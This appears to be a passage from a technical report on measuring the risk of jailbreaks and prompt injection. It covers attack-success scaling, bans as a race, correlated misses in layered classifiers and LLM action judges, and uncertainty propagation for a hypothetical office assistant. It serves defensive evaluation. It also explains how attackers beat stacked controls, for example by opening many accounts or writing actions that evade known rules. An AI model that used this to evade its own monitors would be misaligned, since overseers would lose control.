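If 26% of goals are still unachieved after 100 attempts and a is 0.4, about 10% should still be unachieved after 1,000. *SABER*, the software Microsoft released, also runs the calculation in reverse to estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to achieve a chosen share of goals.

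A tester with a limited budget generally learns more by adding goals than by making more attempts at each one. In a simulation with 10,000 total attempts, Feng and colleagues estimated the parameter *a* most precisely with about ten attempts at each of 1,000 goals.

### How accurate are the forecasts?

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests, using every combination of three automated attacks, two models and two judges. They made 10,000 attempts at each request to establish the true rates, then drew 100 of those attempts and forecast ASR@1000 from them. The average error across the 12 combinations was 1.66 percentage points. The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the abstract gives 1.66, which matches the average of the errors in the results table.

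A simpler forecast had an average error of 12.04 points. It applied 1 − (1 − p)^N to each request separately, using the success rate measured in the 100 attempts. This understates the risk because it assigns zero probability to any request that never succeeded in those attempts, and some of these requests succeed later. Applying the formula to the average success rate overstates the risk.

The test also showed that the ranking of attacks can reverse as attempts increase. Against GPT-4.1-mini, as scored by one of the judges, one attack had a fitted success rate of about 27% on the first attempt and another had about 15%. The second attack overtook the first at 15 attempts, and by 1,000 attempts it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the first.

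An average error of 1.66 points is less impressive for a well-defended system. In all 12 combinations, the attacks eventually achieved at least 72% of the requests, and in ten of them at least 87%, which left little room for large errors. The forecast was too low in nine cases and too high in only two. Its worst forecast put ASR@1000 at 82.5% when the true figure was 88.6%, so it overstated by about half the share of requests that the attacks failed to achieve. These results don't show that the forecast would be as accurate for a system where 1,000 attempts achieve 2% of goals.

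The Beta distribution may also be the wrong shape. By the paper's statistical test, it fitted the data in nine of the 12 combinations, and Feng and colleagues suspect that the other three contain separate groups of very easy and very hard requests. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) applied the model to a different attack and found this pattern, with some requests succeeding on nearly every attempt and many never succeeding in 100 attempts. The model fitted those data only when it included a group of requests with no chance of success.

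Allowing for impossible goals changes the long-run forecast. Under a Beta distribution, an attacker eventually achieves every goal, whereas if 20% of goals are impossible, ASR@N can never exceed 80%. A test of 100 attempts can hardly distinguish the two cases, since an attacker with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt has a 90% chance of failing all 100. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) treats the number of answers before the first unsafe one as a survival time. Medical statisticians record a patient who is alive at the end of a trial as having survived at least that long. Similarly, a tester can record a request that has failed 100 times as needing more than 100 attempts, without calling it impossible.

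Other researchers dispute the N^(−a) law itself. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that success rates do not follow a clean power law, and suggests that the faster, exponential approach to 100% seen in some experiments may come from the limited size of the test sets. If a test set is finite and none of its goals is impossible, then after enough attempts the share of goals not yet achieved falls exponentially, at a rate set by the hardest goal. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) reports that adding an adversarial prompt can change the growth in success from slow and polynomial to exponential. A forecast fitted to a weak attack could therefore be far too low for a stronger one.

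All these calculations assume that the attacker learns nothing from failure. Suppose an attacker starts with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt and doubles that chance after every 100 failures. After 500 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 96%, compared with 39% for an attacker who never improves. Learning requires feedback, so an outsider who gets no reply from the office assistant would improve more slowly than one who gets an automatic reply each time.

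*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that a judge's false positives accumulate over repeated attempts, as real successes do. If a judge wrongly records 2% of failed attempts as successes and its errors are independent, it will record at least one success on 87% of goals after 100 attempts at each, even if the control blocks every attempt.

### Detection as a race

Repeated attempts also give the defender more chances to notice the attacker. Anthropic mentions this as one reason why real attackers may do worse than the automated one in its tests. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, leads to a ban with probability d, and otherwise changes nothing. The attacker's chance P of succeeding before the ban is then:

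P = s + (1 − s − d) × P, which gives P = s / (s + d)

The second term covers attempts where neither happens, after which the attacker faces the same odds again. With s at 0.1% and d at 5%, P is about 2%, even if the attacker can keep trying indefinitely.

An attacker who can open new accounts gets another chance with each one to succeed before being banned. With about 35 accounts, the chance of success reaches one half. Each account lasts about 20 attempts on average, so the attacker makes about 690 attempts in total, roughly as many as would be needed without bans. The bans therefore don't increase the number of attempts needed, but they force the attacker to obtain 35 accounts. They would be more effective if the firm could link the accounts to one person, or if it used the banned attacker's texts to improve its classifier and so reduced s.

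For the office assistant, the firm would ban sender addresses. About 96% of attempts through documents raise an alarm, compared with 18% through the calendar. The table shows the chance that an attacker gets a file before a ban, assuming that attempts are independent and the firm can trace each alarm to a sender.

| When the firm bans a sender | Document route | Calendar route |
|---|---|---|
| At the first alarm | 0.1% | 10% |
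| At the third alarm | 0.3% | 27% |
| After investigating one alarm in 20, chosen at random | 2% | 69% |

The strictest policy protects best but would harm ordinary senders. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, someone who sends 100 legitimate documents has a 63% chance of causing at least one false alarm, but only an 8% chance of causing three or more. Waiting for the third alarm therefore spares most ordinary senders, but it nearly triples the risk through the calendar. The 8% figure would be too low for a security consultancy that often writes about prompt injection, because its false alarms would cluster.

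A ban also has to take effect before the next attempt. If the attacker sends 1,000 different documents overnight and nobody reads the alarms until morning, the chance of a leak is still 63%. An automatic limit on documents per sender would help even if it never identified an attack.

Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which people tried to extract a secret by emailing an assistant that ran on Claude Opus 4.6. None of the 6,000 attempts succeeded, though Google suspended an account because of the number of incoming emails. The lack of successes is encouraging, but even if the attempts were independent, it would be compatible with a success rate of up to 0.05% per email. At that rate, an attacker who sent about 1,400 emails would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once.

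### One success or several

An attacker who wants one confidential file needs only one success. Other attackers need an attack to work consistently, for example to collect a new sales report every week. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that all k attempts succeed is p^k. At p = 50%, ten attempts have a 99.9% chance of at least one success but only a 0.1% chance of ten. If p instead varies across goals according to a Beta(0.4, 4) distribution, at least one of ten attempts succeeds for 41% of goals, but all ten succeed for only about one goal in 4,000.

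Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) propose counting an attack as successful only if a judge finds it harmful in all k evaluations. They tested four attacks on five models with publicly available weights. Raising k from 1 to 10 lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points. The drop disappeared when they removed the randomness from the judge's verdicts, so it came from inconsistent judging rather than unreliable attacks. They report their sample as ten prompts in one place and 1,000 in another.

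The formula p^k applies only when one failure ends the attack. If an attacker needs ten separate files and can try ten times for each, a 50% chance per attempt gives a 99% chance of getting all ten. Requiring several successes therefore gives little protection when the attacker can retry without penalty.

Each retry risks detection and a ban. An attacker who needs k successes before a ban has a [s / (s + d)]^k chance of getting them, because the attacker must avoid a ban before each one. If the policy is to ban at the first alarm, an attacker using the calendar has a 10% chance of getting one file but only a 0.1% chance of getting three. This policy leaves a sizeable risk of a single leak, but it would stop almost anyone who needs the assistant to send files week after week.

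## Do the failure rates of layered controls multiply?

The estimate that the office assistant leaks one file per 1,000 planted documents assumes that its two classifiers fail independently. If they tend to miss the same attacks, the true rate could be up to ten times higher.

### The case for layering

Two classifiers that miss 5% and 10% of attacks would together miss only 0.5% if their misses were independent. A third independent classifier with a 10% miss rate would lower this to 0.05%. Training a single classifier to miss so few attacks would be much harder, so layering looks like an easy way to build a strong defence from mediocre classifiers.

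In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) trace the idea to the old belief that two heads are better than one. They point out that if components failed independently, engineers could build arbitrarily reliable systems from arbitrarily unreliable parts, but they regard this as largely a mathematical curiosity because complete independence rarely if ever occurs in practice.

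Layering controls can still help when their failures are not independent. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) explain in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that a second control lowers the joint miss rate whenever it catches anything the first one misses. Correlation between the misses reduces this benefit but does not remove it.

### An exact rule for two layers

If two controls with miss rates p₁ and p₂ judge the same attacks, the probability that both miss is:

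Joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + r × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

Multiplying the two controls' miss rates gives the correct rate for both missing an attack only if their misses are independent, meaning that the correlation r between them is zero. The correlation is positive if the controls tend to miss the same attacks and negative if they tend to miss different ones.

For the office assistant, only attacks that the model would obey are relevant, because otherwise the judge has no transfer to examine. Suppose the classifier misses 5% of these attacks and the judge misses 10%. The square root is then about 6.5%, so the joint miss rate is 0.5% plus r times 6.5%. The table shows the results if the model still obeys 20% of planted instructions.

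| Correlation, r | Joint miss rate | Judge's miss rate on attacks the classifier missed | Leaks per 1,000 planted documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.08 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5% | 10% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 23% | 2.3 |
| 0.43 | 3.3% | 66% | 6.6 |
| 0.69 | 5% | 100% | 10 |

At a correlation of 0.43, the judge still misses only 10% of all these attacks, but it misses 66% of those that the classifier has already missed. The event tree should use the 66% rate.

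For a given positive correlation between two controls' misses, multiplying their miss rates underestimates the joint miss rate by a larger factor when the controls are better. If each control misses 1% of attacks, a correlation of 0.1 raises the joint miss rate from 0.01% to 0.11%, an 11-fold increase. If each misses 0.1%, the same correlation raises it about 100-fold.

Even without evidence about r, the firm can set limits on the joint miss rate. It can't exceed the smaller of the two miss rates. It can be as low as zero, unless the two rates add up to more than 100%, in which case it is at least the excess over 100%. For the office assistant, the joint miss rate is between 0% and 5%, or zero to ten leaks per 1,000 documents. A firm that wants a cautious figure should use ten, which assumes the judge stops none of the leaks that the other control misses.

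Pairwise correlations do not determine the joint miss rate of three or more controls. Suppose three controls each miss 10% of attacks and every pair has a correlation of zero. Any two of them then both miss 1% of attacks, but the share that all three miss could be anywhere from 0% to 1%, compared with 0.1% if they were fully independent.

### Common causes and the beta factor

Reliability engineers call it a common-cause failure when several components fail for the same reason. Two text classifiers might both miss instructions in a language that neither was trained on, or a firm might let everything through both during an outage.

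The beta factor, β, is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause that also disables the others. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, calls it the standard treatment of common-cause failure. For two controls with the same miss rate p, the usual approximation is:

Joint miss rate ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]²

The first term covers the shared failures and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. If each control misses 5% of attacks and β is 40%, the joint miss rate is 2% + 0.09%, or 2.09%, compared with 0.25% under independence. A third control of the same kind would only reduce the joint rate to 2.003%, and the rate stays above the shared 2% however many the firm adds.

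In a fault tree, the shared cause is a basic event that makes every layer miss, so it forms a cut set by itself. But estimating β takes the same evidence as estimating r, a set of attacks that both controls have classified. The formula also assumes equal miss rates. If the rates differ, the shared part cannot exceed the smaller rate.

Running the same classifier twice is the extreme case, and β is 100% if the classifier is deterministic. Littlewood and colleagues explain that identical copies of a program share its design faults, so they all fail on the same inputs. Changing the input slightly sometimes helps. In an experiment they describe, researchers did this after a program failed, and the chance that it failed again ranged from 0% to 99%, depending on the fault.

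The usual remedy is design diversity, in which separate teams write different programs for the same task. Airbus used it for the flight software of the A320, A330 and A340. Boeing decided against it for the 777's software because keeping teams apart would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch mistakes in the requirements.

### Why varying difficulty is enough

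Programs written by separate teams can fail on the same inputs even if they share no mistake, because some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed this for NASA in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They imagined a population of programs written to one specification and considered the share that fails on a given input x. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* calls this share, θ(x), the difficulty of the input.

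If two programs come from the population at random, the chance that both fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives:

Probability that both fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The variance is zero only if every input that can occur is equally difficult. Otherwise, two randomly chosen programs fail together more often than multiplication predicts. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each have a 40% chance of tails under one condition and a 60% chance under another. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin comes up tails half the time, but both come up tails together 26% of the time instead of 25%.

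The effect can be much larger for classifiers. In the invented example below, two classifiers miss attacks independently within each group.

| Attacks | Share of all attacks | Each classifier's miss rate | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to catch | 90% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Hard to catch | 10% | 50% | 25% |
| All | 100% | 5.9% | 2.5% |

Multiplying the overall rates would give 0.35%, about a seventh of the true figure. The correlation across all attacks is 0.39, although neither classifier's verdict influences the other's. An attacker who used only hard attacks would get past both classifiers a quarter of the time.

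Differences in difficulty between inputs can also greatly increase the number of programs needed to reach a given reliability. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical system in which each program fails on 0.02% of inputs and the majority output is used. If failures were independent, five programs would bring the system's failure probability below one in a billion, but with the variation in difficulty they assumed, it takes seventeen.

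Their result is an average over randomly chosen pairs, so a particular pair can do better. For example, two programs that fail on completely different inputs never fail together. In 1989 Littlewood and Miller extended the model to teams that use different methods, since the inputs that are difficult may depend on the method. Their model replaces the variance in difficulty with the covariance between an input's difficulty under one method and its difficulty under the other. The programs fail together more often than multiplication predicts if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and less often if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. A defender therefore benefits from combining controls that tend to miss different attacks, but has to measure whether they do.

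### Seven safeguards on two small models

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested this on jailbreaks. They protected two openly available models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat, with seven safeguards:

- a filter that looks for text the model finds improbable
- a statistical check for unusual tokens
- two probes that read the model's internal activity at different depths
- a guard model, which is a separate LLM trained to classify requests and answers
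- an added instruction that encourages the model to refuse
- an aggregator that runs several altered copies of the request and follows the majority of the answers

The tests used 100 harmful requests, and each automated attack ran three times from different random starting points. An automated judge decided whether each attack succeeded.

They distinguish three estimands that are easy to confuse:

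| What the test compares | What stays the same | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Same goals | The harmful request, with a separate attack designed for each safeguard | Whether an attacker can achieve the same goals against both safeguards |
| Same inputs | The exact text of the attack | Whether both safeguards miss the same text |
| Assembled stack | Nothing, since the attacker targets the whole system | How often an attacker defeats the system that the firm actually runs |

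The exact rule for two layers applies when their failures are compared on the same inputs. Two safeguards could each fail on every goal but never on the same text, so any attack that worked against one would be stopped by the other.

In the same-goals comparison on Vicuna, the correlations for the 15 pairs without the guard model were between 0.488 and 0.646. Correlations this high can arise without shared weaknesses in the safeguards, because some requests are easier to get answered than others and tend to succeed each time. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack repeatedly against the model with no safeguard, the successes in different runs had an average correlation of 0.620.

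Only five of the 21 pairs of safeguards had correlations above 0.620, none by more than 0.026. The three estimates behind the 0.620 figure differed from each other by up to 0.094, so these differences are well within the noise. The six pairs that included the guard model had correlations of 0.110 or less, because the guard let through too few attacks for its failures to correlate strongly with those of the other safeguards.

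The safeguards were therefore not independent, but the experiment provided no evidence that any two failed together because of a weakness in the safeguards themselves. The average correlation among the 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171 after adjustment for how often each request succeeded without safeguards. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation that failures coincide because some inputs are more difficult than others, although the difficulty here comes largely from the model and the requests, not the safeguards.

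Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same 800 attack texts through all seven safeguards. The improbable-text filter and one of the probes had a correlation of 1.000, but only because neither blocked any of the texts. Four of the safeguards left the model's answer unchanged for at least 770 of the 800 texts. An analyst who saw only the correlation might conclude that two active controls had the same blind spot, so Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend always testing the unprotected model on the same texts.

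That comparison also identifies controls that block many texts but add little protection. On Llama-2, one probe blocked 514 of the 800 texts, but nearly all the attacks it blocked would have failed anyway, so its results had a correlation of 0.965 with those of the unprotected model.

### What happened when the safeguards worked together

Attacks on Vicuna succeeded 74% of the time without safeguards and 57.3% of the time against a stack of six safeguards that excluded the guard model. The best of the six on its own allowed 64.7%, so adding the other five lowered the success rate by only about seven percentage points. Multiplying the six separate success rates gives about 14%. This is far too low, largely because each rate already includes the model's own resistance to attack, so the product counts that resistance six times.

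Alotaibi and Ahmed predicted the rate more carefully by counting the goals the attacker had achieved against every one of the six safeguards in separate tests. This gave 47.3%, ten points below the rate measured with all six together. On Llama-2, the same method predicted 1.3%, but the measured rate was 6.3%.

They attribute these gaps to interactions between the safeguards, but chance in the attack may explain much of the difference. The prediction counts a goal only if every separate attack on it succeeds, so a single chance failure removes it. If each run succeeds on 74% of goals and the correlation between runs is 0.620, two runs against no safeguard would both succeed on only about 67% of goals. Three of the four pairs tested on Vicuna had predicted rates of 65% to 67% and measured rates of 72% to 76%, which is roughly the gap that chance alone would produce. Under either explanation,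 the prediction based on separate attacks was too low.

The guard model was the only control that looked strong against the first type of attack, cutting its success rate from 74% to 3%. It made little difference to a second type, in which an LLM revised its own attacks with about a thirtieth of the search budget. This attack succeeded 22% of the time with no safeguard and 19% of the time against the guard. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that the guard still defeated 81% of attempts, but 78% failed with no safeguard. The comparison slightly understates the guard's effect, because the attacks on protected systems started from the results of the attack on the unprotected model and then searched further.

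The attack used in the test can thus affect which control seems worth adding. The improbable-text filter's results varied even more, as it blocked every text from one type of attack and none from another.

Vicuna-7B and Llama-2 date from 2023 and are far smaller than the leading models of 2026. The experiments covered only single-message jailbreaks, not prompt injection. Alotaibi and Ahmed do not claim that the same pattern holds for larger models or commercial systems. Their method also works less well against strong defences, because a control that almost never fails produces too few failures to correlate. On Llama-2, where attacks on the unprotected model succeeded about 15% of the time, the three estimates of the correlation between repeated runs ranged from 0.171 to 0.504.

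### Rules and judges on agent actions

Yang studied controls that are more like the office assistant's action judge, because they examine an AI agent's proposed action before the agent carries it out. Yang used 1,119 labeled actions. The controls should have blocked 560 of them and allowed 379. The remaining 180 required only a warning, and Yang left them out of the error rates.

One layer was a set of 174 rules that search an action's text for known patterns. The other four were LLM judges, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. The table shows results for two of the Anthropic judges and for one of them with the rules.

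| Pair of controls | Separate miss rates | Predicted joint miss rate if independent | Measured joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two LLM judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |
| Rules and one LLM judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |

Each judge missed almost half of the dangerous actions that the other had missed. The correlation between their misses was 0.43, the figure used for the office assistant above. The rules missed only about 12% of the actions that the judge had missed, close to their overall miss rate of 13.4%. Adding the rules to the judge therefore caught more dangerous actions than adding a second judge, even though the rules were less accurate on their own.

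Seven joint misses are too few to establish independence. The exact 95% interval for that joint miss rate is about 0.5% to 2.6%, so the true rate could be nearly twice the predicted one. Before collecting the judges' verdicts again, Yang set a standard for how close to independence a pair had to be, and no pair that included the rules met it in the main analysis. Yang therefore concludes only that the study detected no correlation between the rules and the judges.

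Combining judges from different companies did not clearly work better than combining judges from the same company. Yang added a judge from DeepSeek, and its misses correlated with those of the other four about as strongly as the Anthropic judges' misses correlated with each other. A firm that buys two LLM judges from different suppliers may therefore get little more protection than if it bought both from the same supplier.

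### The effective number of layers

To express such results on one scale, Yang calculates how many independent layers would give the measured joint miss rate:

Effective number of layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and g is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. For two layers, g is the square root of p₁ × p₂. If the misses are independent, the result equals the actual number of layers.

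The two judges, which each miss 10.5% and both miss the same 5.2%, have an effective number of ln(0.052) / ln(0.105), or 1.3. For the rules and one judge, it is about 2.1. The office assistant's two classifiers would have an effective number of 2 if they were uncorrelated and 1.3 if their correlation were 0.43.

The lowest possible value, or floor, is 1 only if all the layers have the same miss rate. If the rates differ, the floor is higher, because the stack does at least as well as its best layer, and that layer's miss rate is below the average, g. For miss rates of 5% and 10%, the floor is 1.13. Yang recommends reporting the floor with the result, as in the next table, where an escalation to a human counts as a miss.

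| Stack | Actual layers | Effective number of layers | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two LLM judges | 2 | 1.22 to 1.44 | 1.02 to 1.17 |
| Rules and one judge | 2 | 1.86 to 2.09 | 1.01 to 1.09 |
| Four judges | 4 | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| Rules and four judges | 5 | 2.77 | 1.14 |

Four judges together were equivalent to fewer than two independent layers. All five controls were equivalent to an estimated 2.77 independent layers, but the 95% interval is wide (2.1 to 3.8) because there were only two cases that all five missed.

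A stack can have a high effective number and still be unsafe. Two independent controls that each miss half of attacks have an effective number of 2, but together they miss a quarter of attacks.

A control's accuracy on its own was also a poor predictor of how much it added to the other controls. Yang extended the rules with a pack for cloud services, which lowered the miss rate of the rules alone from 13.9% to 11.1%, again counting escalations as misses. But the pack caught no dangerous action that any combination of three judges had missed, because the judges already caught the cases it improved.

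### Why the rules may do worse elsewhere

In Yang's study, no attacker adapted to the controls. Someone who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them, leaving only the judge to catch it. If the judge's miss rate on such actions stayed at 10.5%, the stack would miss eight times as many attacks as it did in the test.

Even without an attacker, the rules' miss rate depended heavily on the kind of action. It was about 6% on each of two collections. Yang's project had used one to tune the rules and the other to add missing ones. The miss rate was 52.9% on the third collection, which covered cloud services and other subjects outside the rules' original scope. The rules and all three collections came from Yang's project.

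Yang also tested the rules and three judges on 558 dangerous commands from another research team. The rules missed 431 of them, and the judges missed between 336 and 407. On these commands, the misses of the rules and a judge were only about halfway from complete overlap to independence, though they still overlapped less than the misses of two judges. Most controls tended to miss the same commands, as they would if some commands were much harder to catch than others.

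Several results depended on how escalations were counted. A control escalates an action when it asks a human to decide instead of blocking or allowing it. OpenAI's judge escalated 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. If escalations counted as catches, its miss rate was 1.4% and it looked like by far the best judge, but if they counted as misses, the rate was 9.8% and it looked ordinary. Counting escalations one way or the other reversed five of Yang's conclusions.

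Whether a firm should count escalations as catches or misses depends on how it handles them. Most are catches if an attentive reviewer handles each one, but they are misses if nobody reads them and the action proceeds after a delay. The study had no human reviewers, so it couldn't measure how many dangerous actions people would approve.

Yang could not determine how much of the correlation between judges came from difficulty. Estimates ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on which other controls were used to measure difficulty and how escalations were counted. Like Alotaibi and Ahmed, Yang did not treat the rest of the correlation as proof that the controls share a particular flaw.

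### False alarms accumulate

An attack succeeds only if every layer misses it, but one layer is enough to block a legitimate document. If several controls with false-alarm rates f₁, f₂ and so on make independent errors, the stack's false-alarm rate is:

1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₙ)

The table shows a stack of identical controls that each miss 5% of attacks and block 1% of legitimate documents. The third column uses the beta factor of 40% from the earlier example.

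| Number of controls | Joint miss rate if independent | Joint miss rate if β is 40% | False-alarm rate if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 2.09% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 0.013% | 2.003% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 2.000% | 4.9% |

If the misses share a cause, going from two controls to five more than doubles the false alarms and catches hardly any more attacks.

Correlation has the opposite effect on false alarms. If the controls tend to block the same legitimate documents, the total false-alarm rate grows more slowly as controls are added, and with complete overlap it equals the highest single rate. In Yang's study, the rules and the DeepSeek judge each raised false alarms on 17 of 246 harmless actions. Six of these overlapped, so together they blocked 28, compared with about 33 if their errors had been independent. A firm that adds a very different control to catch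 new attacks may also get new false alarms.

Combining seven safeguards on Vicuna blocked more harmless requests than testing the safeguards separately suggested. Alotaibi and Ahmed used 100 harmless requests, and the model refused eight of them without any safeguards. When they tested each safeguard separately, at least one caused a refusal for 60 of the requests. That number would have been 81 if the errors were independent, so the separate refusals overlapped considerably. But the full stack refused 83, including 23 that the model would have answered with any one safeguard alone. On another 400 harmless requests, the stack refused all but two.

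The extra refusals occurred because the safeguards affect one another. Some safeguards change the request or the model's instructions, so later ones examine a different text or answer than they did when tested alone. No formula that uses only the rates measured separately can account for this.

A stack of two controls can be set to block an input only when both flag it. This reduces false alarms, but an attack then succeeds if either control misses it. If the controls are independent and have miss rates of 5% and 10%, the stack misses 14.5% of attacks, compared with 0.5% when either control can block on its own.

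### Testing the controls together

The firm can estimate the correlation between the office assistant's two classifiers by running them on the same attacks with blocking switched off. It would plant instructions in 5,000 test documents, let the assistant act on them in an isolated copy of the system, and record whether each classifier flagged each attack that led to a transfer. At the assumed rates, the model would follow about 1,000 of the instructions, and the incoming-text classifier would miss about 50 of those.

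The judge's miss rate on those 50 attacks is the number to use in the event tree. If the misses are independent, the judge should miss about five. At a correlation of 0.43 it would miss about 33, and the exact 95% interval for its miss rate on these attacks would run from about 51% to 79%. That interval is wide, but it excludes the 10% in the original tree. However, this test will not reveal whether both classifiers do well only because the test attacks are too easy.

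The test also leaves out interactions between controls, because it records what each control would do without letting it block or change anything. The firm therefore also needs to test the assembled system in its normal configuration, preferably with attackers who target the whole system. This measures the joint miss rate directly, so the analyst doesn't have to assume a value for r or β. Alotaibi and Ahmed and Yang both recommend measuring the assembled system, but they still see a use for testing individual controls, which is cheaper and helps show which controls are worth including.

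Testing a strong stack of controls produces few failures to learn from. All 300 attacks on the seven-safeguard version of Llama-2 failed. If the attacks were independent, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 1% on the success rate. The true bound is higher because the attacks pursued only 100 different goals. Such a test also cannot show which safeguards stopped the attacks. The guard model alone let through only 1.3% of attacks, so the other six safeguards may have added almost nothing except refusals.

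The result of testing the whole stack of controls applies only to the arrangement tested, so even a change in their order is a reason to repeat the test. The risk register should have an entry for the whole stack as well as one for each control.

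## How does uncertainty carry through a multi-step attack?

The office assistant's leak rate of one in 1,000 planted documents is the product of three rates, and the firm knows none of them exactly. If an analyst enters a single number for each rate in the tree, the result is also a single number, with no indication of how wrong it might be. The analyst can instead enter a range for each rate and calculate the resulting range for the leak rate.

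### Chance and ignorance

A classifier whose miss rate is known to be 10% and one whose miss rate is equally likely to be 1% or 19% both have a 10% chance of missing the next attack. But out of 1,000 attacks, the first will probably miss between 80 and 120, while the second will miss about 10 or about 190. A firm that planned for 100 misses from the second would be badly wrong either way.

Risk analysts call the variation between 80 and 120 aleatory uncertainty, because it is due to chance. The gap between 10 and 190 is due to ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty. *Fuzzy Fault Trees Formalized* (2024) points out that fault trees involve both kinds, because failures vary naturally and nobody knows the exact failure rates.

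Testing reduces only ignorance of the miss rate. If the classifier with the unknown rate catches 20 attacks in a row, the probability that its miss rate is 1% rises from 50% to 98%. If the firm already knows that the rate is 10%, more tests cannot narrow the range of 80 to 120, because that spread comes from which attacks happen to arrive.

### Monte Carlo propagation

Monte Carlo simulation is a common way to carry ignorance about several rates through a tree:

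1. Give each uncertain rate a probability distribution that reflects what the firm knows about it.
2. Draw one value at random from each distribution.
3. Put those values into the tree and calculate the probability of the top event.
4. Repeat thousands of times and keep every result.
5. Average the results to get the mean, and sort them to read off the percentiles.

Suppose the firm thinks that each rate on the document route could be wrong by a factor of 3. It sees a 5% chance that the true rate is more than three times its estimate, and a 5% chance that it is less than a third. The estimates of 5%, 20% and 10% are then medians, and the 90% ranges are 1.7% to 15% for the incoming-text classifier, 6.7% to 60% for the model and 3.3% to 30% for the action judge. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve, fits this description. Three draws might look like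 this:

| Draw | Classifier misses | Model obeys | Judge misses | Leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 31% | 6% | 0.06% |
| 2 | 8% | 18% | 15% | 0.22% |
| 3 | 5.5% | 9% | 24% | 0.12% |

The product of lognormal rates is also lognormal, so in this case a formula gives the answer that the simulation would approach. If the errors in the three rates are independent, the 95th percentile of the leak rate exceeds its median by a factor of:

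3^√3 ≈ 6.7

The median leak rate is 0.1%, and the 90% range runs from 0.015% to 0.67%, a factor of about 6.7 either side of the median. That factor is much smaller than 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 because a draw that is high for one rate is often low for another. The mean is about 0.2%, twice the median, because a few very high draws raise it. Expected harm depends on the mean, so the firm should expect about two leaks from 1,000 planted documents, although multiplying its best estimates for the three rates predicts only one.

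The lognormal distribution is only an approximation because it has no upper limit, so about one draw in 125 puts the model's rate of obedience above 100%. This hardly affects the results here, but a Beta distribution, which stays between 0% and 100%, is safer for rates that could be high.

More draws make the simulation more precise, but they add no knowledge about attacks. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) warns that people may mistake the apparent precision of a probabilistic estimate for accuracy, especially when the uncertainty comes mainly from missing knowledge.

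If an analyst with no data treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, multiplying three such rates implies 97% confidence that fewer than half of attacks succeed, which is a strong claim to make without evidence. OR gates have the opposite effect. In an example from *Quantitative system risk assessment from incomplete data with belief networks* (2019), a uniform prior put the average probability of the top event at 99.95%, with a 95% interval only 0.4 percentage points wide. The true value was 17.1%. An analyst should check what the chosen distributions imply for the top event before adding any data.

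### When one mistake affects every rate

The errors in the three rates may not be independent. If the firm measured all three on the same collection of planted instructions, and real attackers write better ones, all three rates would be too low. In the extreme case, a single unknown factor multiplies every rate, so if one is three times too low, the others are too. The 95th percentile of the product of the three rates is then 27 (3 × 3 × 3) times its median.

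| Leak rate on the document route | Independent errors | Partly shared errors (correlation 0.5) | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 0.015% | 0.007% | 0.004% |
| Median | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 95th percentile | 0.67% | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| Mean | 0.20% | 0.38% | 0.74% |

The mean of a lognormal distribution is its median times e^(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. Each rate has a σ of 0.67. The product of the three rates has a σ of √3 × 0.67, or 1.16, if the errors are independent, and 3 × 0.67, or 2.0, if they are fully shared. The lognormal approximation allows rates above 100%, which matters more when the errors are fully shared. Capping every rate at 100% would lower the mean in that case from 0.74% to about 0.66%.

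The mean rises because the mean of a square is larger than the square of the mean. Take two controls that fail independently and have the same unknown miss rate, either 1% or 19%. The average rate is 10%, and squaring it gives a joint miss rate of 1%. But if the rate is 1%, the joint miss rate is 0.01%, and if the rate is 19%, it is 3.61%. The average of those two is 1.81%. In general:

Mean of p² = (mean of p)² + variance of p

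Nuclear risk analysts call this effect the state-of-knowledge correlation, and they have to allow for it when a plant has several valves of the same type. The valves may fail independently, but the analyst uses one estimated failure rate for all of them, so any error in it applies to every valve. Eckhardt and Lee's formula for programs that fail together has the same form, but it describes real differences in difficulty between inputs. With the state-of-knowledge correlation, each control can have a fixed failure rate, and the analyst is uncertain only about its value.

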